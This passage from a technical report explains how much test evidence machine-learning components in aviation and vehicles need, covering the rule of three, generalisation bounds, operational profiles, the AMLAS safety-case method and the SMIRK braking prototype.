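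Some safety engineers use a Bayesian estimate instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives it as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which assumes that every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test. After three trials without a failure, the estimate is 1/5, or 20%. This is more sensible than the observed 0%, but it is only a best guess, so a safety argument that needs an upper bound should still use the 63%.

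The rule of three depends on four assumptions:

- *The trials are independent.* Suppose go-arounds come in groups of ten per storm, and the component gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. Then 3,000 go-arounds amount to only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%.
- *Each trial has the same failure probability.* In practice, the developers have to draw test cases at random from the conditions of real use.
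- *The labels are correct.* If a labelling program records a go-around as a landing, the test cannot count it as a miss.
- *The component is fixed before the test.* This includes the threshold at which it raises an alarm.

Almost any detector can catch every case in a test if it raises enough false alarms, so the choice of threshold matters. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues studied software that estimates the ages of shop customers, and set the threshold after each test so that the software caught every customer under 18. They warn that choosing the threshold afterwards can make the software look more reliable than it is. In a simulation with 600 minors, catching all of them required a threshold of 26.9 years, and the software sent 29% of the adults for a manual check.

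*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops more conservative bounds for tests that may not be independent. These bounds protect a team from overconfidence but do not make a small sample more informative.

### A million approaches to test one miss rate

According to the SafeOPS project's figures, about three approaches in 1,000 end in a go-around. If an airport requires a predictor that misses fewer than one go-around in 1,000, then by the rule of three the developers need to test it on about 3,000 go-arounds without a miss to show that it meets this requirement. To collect that many go-arounds, they would have to record roughly a million approaches (3,000/0.003).

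Frankfurt had 650 go-arounds in 2019, so this would take more than four and a half years of its traffic, all reserved for testing. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 go-arounds, or nearly 1.6 million approaches.

False alarms are much easier to measure, because normal landings are so common. But even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false warnings. Take an invented predictor that catches 50% of go-arounds and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal landings. In 100,000 approaches, the results would be:

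| | Go-arounds | Normal landings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| No warning | 150 | 99,600 | 99,750 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only 150 of the predictor's 250 warnings, or 60%, are right. At an airport with one go-around per 1,000 approaches, only a third of its warnings would be right. If the developers tested it on equal numbers of go-arounds and landings, 99.8% of its warnings would be right, and controllers would then see a much larger share of false warnings in use than the developers saw in testing.

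### From a safety target to a model metric

A team also has to know what error rate to aim for. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives one from an aircraft safety target. The example is the crew-alert function of an emergency braking system adapted from earlier research. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network detects No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. A further step confirms a sign if the network has detected it in enough of 12 successive images. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the system is an extra layer of protection.

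| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Set a limit for alert failures, which have a minor effect | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Allocate part of it to signs that the component misses | 4 in 10,000 flights |
| Adjust for the average flight, which has two signs and lasts four hours | 2 in 10,000 taxi operations |
| Choose a confirmation rule | At least 6 detections in 12 images |
| Derive the highest true miss rate per image | 12.4% |
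| Set a stricter limit for the miss rate in tests | 10% |
| Calculate how many independent samples the test needs | 26,393 |

The middle of the derivation uses the binomial distribution. The system fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in at least seven of the 12 images. If it misses each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of this is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

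where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. At *p* = 0.124 the result is about 2 in 10,000, exactly the target. At *p* = 0.1 it is about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore meet a target that looks 500 times stricter, because the system gets 12 chances to see each sign.

The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average measured on *N* independent samples is likely to be from the true average:

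P(|true error − measured error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*N*ε²).

Pai sets the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the difference between 12.4% and 10%. Solving for *N* gives ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.012²), or 26,393. Pai notes that this is pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution. The usual normal approximation would give about 6,800.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Successive images of the same sign are very similar, and if snow covers the sign, the network will probably miss it in all 12. If snow hides one sign in 1,000 and the network misses 10% of images otherwise, the miss rate per image rises only to 10.1%, but the system now misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target.

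Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them. This is reasonable as long as the developers also test the original target directly. Measuring only the miss rate per image would not do this, as the snow example shows. By the rule of three, the developers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no missed sign. Testing 2,200 encounters would supply more than 26,393 images, but far fewer independent samples.

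The example also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign. It leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. Even so, the method suits an early project because a team can use it before collecting any data. It shows which numbers the team will need and how much testing those numbers imply.

### Generalisation bounds

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to get a simple version of the generalisation bound that EASA asks for under LM-04. The gap between the measured error and the true error stays within this bound with a stated probability, here 99.9%.

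A bound from a separate test set works for any model, however large, but it uses up data that the team could have trained on. The team could try to calculate a bound from the training data instead. The difficulty is that the training algorithm chose this model because it did well on those data. The bound therefore has to hold for every model that the algorithm could have chosen. If there are *M* of them, the simplest version is

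P(gap > ε for any of the models) ≤ 2*M*e^(−2*N*ε²).

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible versions. With 26,393 samples and the same 0.001 probability, the bound allows the true error to be up to 2,050 percentage points higher than the measured error. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound is true but useless, or "vacuous" in the technical term. More advanced bounds take account of the model's structure or how it learns, but they are often vacuous for large networks too.

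In EASA's MLEAP research project, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried several bounds on a standard set of clothing images, then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP Final Report* that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The full report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), adds that bounds calculated before training seemed looser than those calculated afterwards. Some measures used to predict generalisation even gave predictions in the wrong direction.

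The consortium also stresses that the bounds assume the data is representative, which is often untrue. It recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, prediction intervals and an analysis of the remaining errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, for example, experts need to know what the other 5% of cases have in common.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) presents bounds that, unlike many earlier ones, do not require developers to compress or otherwise alter the network. However, a bound of 40% would count as non-vacuous, and it would not help a team that has to show an error below 12.4%.

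Even a tight bound covers only the average error. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a hypothetical example of a train that must detect people on the track and may miss at most one in 100 million. A system that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million would miss about one in 100 million on average, if the two groups were equally common. Wiesbrock concludes that the developers must show that the system meets the limit for each group. The same applies to fog, night and individual airports, and each group needs its own test cases.

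### The operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Without one, an overall test score has no clear meaning. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but in Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time.

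A team can correct such a result by measuring the error separately for each kind of input and weighting each error by how often that kind of input really occurs. Wiesbrock points out that this changes the statistical significance of the result. If a few foggy approaches represent thousands, one error among them can change the overall estimate.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measures reliability as the probability that a model misclassifies a random input from real use, so the measure depends on the operational profile. The paper distinguishes testing to assess reliability from testing to find faults. A team looking for faults should concentrate on difficult cases, such as snow or low sun, but the failure rate in such a test does not indicate how often the component will fail in service.

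A representative sample may also contain too few rare cases. If one approach in 50 is in fog, a random sample of 600 approaches will contain about 12 in fog. The MLEAP consortium describes this as a trade-off between representing real conditions and covering rare ones. A practical solution is to collect extra approaches in fog, report their results separately, and weight them only when calculating overall error.

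Early projects often have to guess the profile because nobody has used the product yet. They should at least write the guess down so that a later team can recalculate the results when it learns the real frequencies.

### Changes to the data, model or hardware

Test results apply to one model, on one platform, under one operational profile. If an airport changes its approach routes or replaces its radar, the inputs change, and the old error rate may no longer hold even though the model has not changed.

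Retraining produces a new model, which may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. The team can test the new model on the old test set, but only if it has not used the earlier test results to improve the model. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that testing several models on the same data can invalidate the guarantees unless developers control it carefully. Suppose a team tests 20 models on 3,000 go-arounds, and each model misses one go-around in 1,000 on average. Each model has a 5% chance of missing none. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one model misses none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that reported only that model would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

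Cima and colleagues also consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold when the model moves from the development computer to the operational one. Until a project repeats its tests on the target hardware, its test results apply to the trained model, not to the component that would fly.

### What small samples can support

A team can reject a design with very little data. Suppose a predictor must miss no more than one go-around in 1,000, but it misses three of the first ten. If it met the requirement, the chance of three or more misses in ten would be about one in eight million. The team can stop testing and change the design. After ten successes, it could have concluded only that the miss rate was probably below 26%.

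Small samples are also good at revealing common failures. If a network fails on one approach in ten, 30 independent approaches have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. Engineers can then investigate whether the cause was fog, a wrong label or a shadow on the runway. The same 30 approaches will probably not include a failure that occurs once in 1,000 approaches, so a short list of known failure modes is not evidence that no others exist.

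A team can also use early results to set provisional requirements. If a prototype misses 15% of images, the team can use Pai's method to calculate how many chances the system would need to see each sign, or how much the network would have to improve. The team should record the number of trials and the upper bound with each figure, because a later team can use even a modest claim such as "no errors in 60 approaches, so an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence".

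### Simulation and formal verification

Simulation can supply many more trials, including some too dangerous to fly, but random sampling wastes most of them when failures are rare. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss and Kochenderfer (2023) fit a simple statistical model to the results so far, use it to predict where failures are likely, and run the next simulations there. They then estimate the overall failure probability by weighting the results by how often each condition should occur. They tested the method on problems including a neural runway detector, and report more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples. When they published, a project was using the method to supplement FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft.

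The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator and the assumed operational profile. If the simulator never puts a vehicle on the runway, a go-around predictor could pass a million simulated approaches and still miss every go-around caused by one. The team can check for such gaps by recreating a small set of recorded real approaches in the simulator. If the network fails on 5 of 50 real approaches but on none of the recreated ones, the simulator lacks something important.

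Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check every input in a defined range, so it does not depend on sampling within that range. For example, it might prove that no brightness change of up to 5% will alter the network's answer for a particular picture. The MLEAP consortium finds that current methods mostly prove such local properties. A proof about one picture does not extend to another. Proofs over the whole input space are practical mainly when the network has few inputs and each has a clear meaning, as in collision avoidance. For camera images, even defining the set of all valid inputs is hard.

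A stable answer may also be wrong. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, a proof could show that it makes the same mistake at every brightness level. Formal verification therefore lets each correctly labelled test picture cover a small range of inputs instead of a single point, but the team still needs enough different pictures. Dong and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence by dividing the input space into small cells, estimating how often the model is wrong within each cell, and weighting the cells by the operational profile. Their result still depends on data from real use, which are needed to set the weights.

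## How do other industries handle incomplete safety evidence?

Other industries often handle incomplete evidence by stating the gaps and restricting the system's use until developers close them. Their main tool is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns only safety. Some regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control require one (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

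A prototype's safety case depends heavily on its stated use. A pedestrian detector that is far from ready for public roads may still have a sound case for a few supervised runs on a test track.

### The parts of an assurance case

Suppose a company is developing a pedestrian detector for a small electric shuttle. A camera films the road, and if a neural network detects a person in the shuttle's path, the shuttle brakes. The company wants to try this on a closed track with foam dummies. Its safety case might include the following parts.

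| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The track runs are acceptably safe for the staff |
| Context | Dry weather, daylight, at most 20 km/h, nobody near the shuttle's path |
| Argument | If the detector misses a dummy, the safety driver can brake, and if the driver fails too, the shuttle hits only foam |
| Evidence | Brake tests, the driver's training record, an inspection of the fence |
| Assumption | The gate stays locked during each run |
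| Open gap | The team has not tested the detector in rain |

The developers of a full safety case divide its main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They often draw these claims as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a symbol for a claim that still needs support.

EASA's list of objectives requires every applicant to consider the same topics, so it is hard to forget one, but a record of met and unmet objectives does not show how much a gap matters for a particular use. In an assurance case, the developers have to explain this, for example by arguing that the gap on rain is harmless as long as the shuttle runs only in dry weather. However, they choose the claims themselves and may leave out an awkward topic.

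### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component as the component is developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version, which was written mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning.

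The method has six stages. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

1. *Scoping.* The developers work out what the car's safety requires of the component. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The output is this set of safety requirements.
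2. *Requirements.* The developers translate these into terms that suit a trained model. Here they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that reflects missed, false and misplaced detections, across a stated range of weather, light and damage to signs. The outputs are the machine-learning requirements and the results of checking them by expert review or simulation.
3. *Data management.* The outputs are data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, validation results, and three data sets, for development, internal testing and independent verification.
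4. *Model learning.* The outputs are the model, a log of the decisions behind it, and the internal test results.
5. *Model verification.* Testers who are independent of the developers use data that the developers have not seen. The outputs are the verification results and a record of how the testers obtained them.
6. *Model deployment.* The team installs the model in the system and repeats the tests there. In the 2025 version, the outputs include a log of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, a report on whether they hold, and the results of integration tests.

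Each stage also produces a written argument, and the six arguments together form the safety case for the component. The stages cover only the component, so developers need another method for the rest of the car, such as York's companion guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

The second stage is a weak point in the stop-sign example because a detector could score 0.90 with few false detections and still find signs in fewer than 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. They also list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

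The third stage shows how a case deals with imperfect data. The example has six conditions, including rain with four levels and damage with three, which make 1,728 combinations. The team needs samples of every combination that can occur. The pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. There are too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. The team must record and justify each decision, and a reviewer can then object that synthetic rain may not look enough like real rain.

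### Stages that a prototype can finish

A prototype team can begin all six stages, but whether it can finish them depends on the intended use. The table gives a rough judgement for a team with a working model and no final vehicle.

| Stage | What the team can do now | What it needs to finish the stage for a product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Write requirements for an assumed vehicle | A real vehicle design and an agreed level of acceptable risk |
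| 2. Requirements | Translate them and check them in simulation | Settled requirements from stage 1 |
| 3. Data management | Write data requirements and collect a first set | Data that represent the real operating conditions |
| 4. Model learning | Finish it for one version of the model | A model trained on the final data |
| 5. Model verification | Test against provisional requirements | Independent testers and enough new data |
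| 6. Model deployment | Test in simulation or with some real hardware | The target hardware, and monitoring in service |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) completed all six stages of AMLAS for a prototype by restricting its use to a simulator. The prototype, SMIRK, is an emergency braking system for cars. A radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network decides from camera images whether it is a pedestrian. SMIRK is meant to operate only on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed all 34 documents, data sets and other items that the 2021 version of AMLAS prescribes.

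The network initially produced false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, above the 0.1% limit set by one of its requirements. The team had planned for this with a "safety cage", which includes an autoencoder like the one in ADIMA and rejects objects that look unlike the training data. With the cage, the rate fell to 0.015%. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked at the first possible moment and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

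Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to a real car, but think data management and deployment would change the most. One reason is that a simulated scene contains only what somebody puts in it. The developers had to add cylinders to the training images so that the network would learn that some objects are not people. The simulator provided no evidence about the dustbins, statues and posters of people found on a real street.

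The team applied AMLAS only after some initial prototyping, and found that this informal work sped up the safety engineering. A research group can therefore start without a formal safety case, provided it keeps the records it will need later.

### Versions of a case for limited uses

Safety engineers often issue a safety case in successive versions, commonly called preliminary, interim and operational. Each version supports permission for a limited use, and the evidence from that use goes into the next. AMLAS does not prescribe these versions, but Hawkins and colleagues describe suitable trials for its last stage, including simulation, test tracks with experienced drivers, and shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while an established one does the work.

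The shuttle company could proceed like this:

| Version | Permitted use | Main claim | What the claim relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Simulation and recorded video | The tests endanger nobody, and the planned work could supply the missing evidence | The detector controls no vehicle |
| First interim | Track runs with foam dummies | The runs are safe even if the detector fails | The driver, the low speed and the fence |
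| Second interim | Shadow operation on a public route | The detector does not affect the driving | A human driver, and no connection to the brakes |
| Operational | Service without a safety driver | The shuttle is acceptably safe for the public | The detector, its monitor and a fallback |

The safety argument for the track runs does not depend on the detector working. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the shuttle at 5 m/s², it stops in about 11.4 metres. The company keeps everybody at least 25 metres from the shuttle's path, so if the detector missed every dummy, the trial would fail but nobody would get hurt.

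The opposite error, braking for no reason, needs its own argument. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver cannot counteract it and that it could be fatal on a road. On the track, no vehicle follows the shuttle and the driver wears a seat belt, so a sudden stop from 20 km/h should do little harm.

This permission is narrow. If the company replaced the dummy with a stunt performer, a missed detection followed by a slow reaction could kill someone, and the case would no longer support the trial. If the team retrains the network, moves the camera or wants to drive in the rain, permission should also lapse until somebody has checked which claims still hold.

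Suppose the detector finds the dummy in all 200 track runs. By the rule of three, its miss rate is probably below 1.5%, but this bound applies only to foam dummies in dry daylight. If the safety assessment for service allows one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, the company needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. A shuttle in shadow operation that meets 200 pedestrians a day could collect these in 150 days, or longer if many of the pedestrians are the same commuters at the same crossing. Staff would also have to check the video for people the detector missed.

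The importance of a gap in the evidence can change from one version of the safety case to the next. If the training data contain no children, the company needs only to record this in the preliminary case. It can accept the gap in the first interim case because no children are on the track. In shadow operation, the human driver protects children, and the company can collect the missing pictures. For the operational case, the company has to close the gap because it cannot keep children off a public street.

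Limited use can also reveal hazards that nobody predicted. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that had applied AMLAS to an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team found that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to revise its original hazard analysis, which did not include this error.

### Guidance for road vehicles, defence and space

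Current guidance in other sectors mostly adjusts its requirements to risk and intended use, not to technical maturity. The main document on AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which helps manufacturers build a convincing argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk. It applies to vehicles in series production, not one-off test vehicles, though a prototype team could still use it to see what a product will need. It builds on ISO 26262, the general safety standard for vehicle electronics, which grades requirements by risk. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

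UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard describes what a safety case should contain, but UL says it does not set an acceptable level of risk, a pass mark, or a benchmark for road tests of prototypes. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Developers have to add topics that matter for their own product, and they cannot argue that a vehicle is safe merely because they have covered every item in the standard.

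In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose an approach for the US Department of Defense, where several of them work. The main claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. This claim covers effectiveness as well as safety, so a harmless system that failed at its mission would not satisfy it. Developers prepare, establish and then maintain assurance in three phases, with approval gates along the way. Assurance depends on continued checks because the system or its surroundings may change.

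| Guidance | Do requirements depend on maturity? | Do they depend on risk? | Do they depend on permitted use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No, it covers series production | Yes, through ISO 26262 | Partly, because each argument has a stated context |
| UL 4600 | No | Yes, but developers must justify the level they accept | Partly, because each case covers a stated product and environment |
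| US defence proposal | Partly, through its three phases | Yes, the remaining risk must be tolerable for the mission | Yes, through the defined scope and approval gates |
| AMLAS | No, but teams repeat the stages as the component develops | Yes, more critical models need more independent verification | Yes, the case covers a defined system and environment |

The European space standards body ECSS has published a handbook on machine learning. ECSS handbooks are non-binding guidance, so each project has to agree with its customer on the evidence a mission needs. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* also includes a space case study, a satellite that detects wildfires. The space company Craft Prospect first applied the method to a simulated version of such a mission. According to Paterson and colleagues, the case centres on two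 hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. The simulated mission has the same hazards as a real one, but a fire missed in simulation puts no one at risk.

None of these documents contains a ready-made set of lighter requirements for prototypes. A prototype team has to get them by limiting how the prototype is used, as the shuttle company did.

### Persuasive arguments and weak evidence

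The main criticism of assurance cases is that developers write them to persuade. A team that wants to start its trial will naturally look for evidence in favour of its claims, and a long, orderly argument can make weak evidence look strong. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards that a careful analysis should have found.

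Templates may make the problem worse. Paterson and colleagues warn that an argument copied into the wrong setting can be dangerous. Their templates reduce this danger by leaving blanks for the details of each system, but a team can fill them in without much thought. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers a prototype tool that assembles the case as engineers add each item. This saves work, but the finished diagram looks much the same whether the evidence is good or bad.

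SMIRK's developers were unusually open, but their published safety case still has two weak points of this kind. The first is the source of its pass mark, which required the network to identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. The team took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then tested whether it was workable for SMIRK, which it was, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents.

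The second weak point is in the verification results. The safety cage reduced false detections but made SMIRK miss pedestrians in 2,762 more images. In all of these images the pedestrian was within 50 metres, and in 2,546 it was an adult male figure. The overall miss rate at this range was 3.2%, well below the 7% limit. But if images of men and women were almost equal in number within 50 metres, as they were in the data overall, SMIRK missed between 8% and 9% of the men there, which is over the limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. Their log of known errors discusses children and partly hidden pedestrians but not men.

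The usual reply to the criticism is independent review and a deliberate search for evidence against each claim. AMLAS includes some of this in its fifth stage, where testers look for realistic ways to make the model fail and keep their data secret from the developers. The ISO document has sections on evaluating the assurance argument and on re-evaluating it periodically while the vehicle is in use. Review can work only if the reviewers see the detailed results. Borg and colleagues published separate results for each group, so readers can find the problem with male figures, which the 3.2% average alone would have hidden.

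Companies may resist such openness. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. They accept that this makes the work less trustworthy. Even a thorough review can't supply missing evidence. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) concludes that assurance for autonomous AI systems still has gaps compared with assurance for conventional safety-critical systems, and suggests combining several extensions to existing methods to reduce them.

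For a small trial, the search for counter-evidence can be simple. A reviewer of the shuttle case might doubt that the driver will react in 1.5 seconds after an hour of uneventful runs. With a reaction time of 3 seconds, the shuttle would stop in about 20 metres, within the 25-metre margin, but at 4 seconds it would need slightly more than 25 metres. The reviewer could ask the company to disable the detector without warning late in a session and measure how long the driver takes to brake. If the driver takes close to 4 seconds, the company needs a wider margin, shorter sessions or a lower speed before the trial continues.
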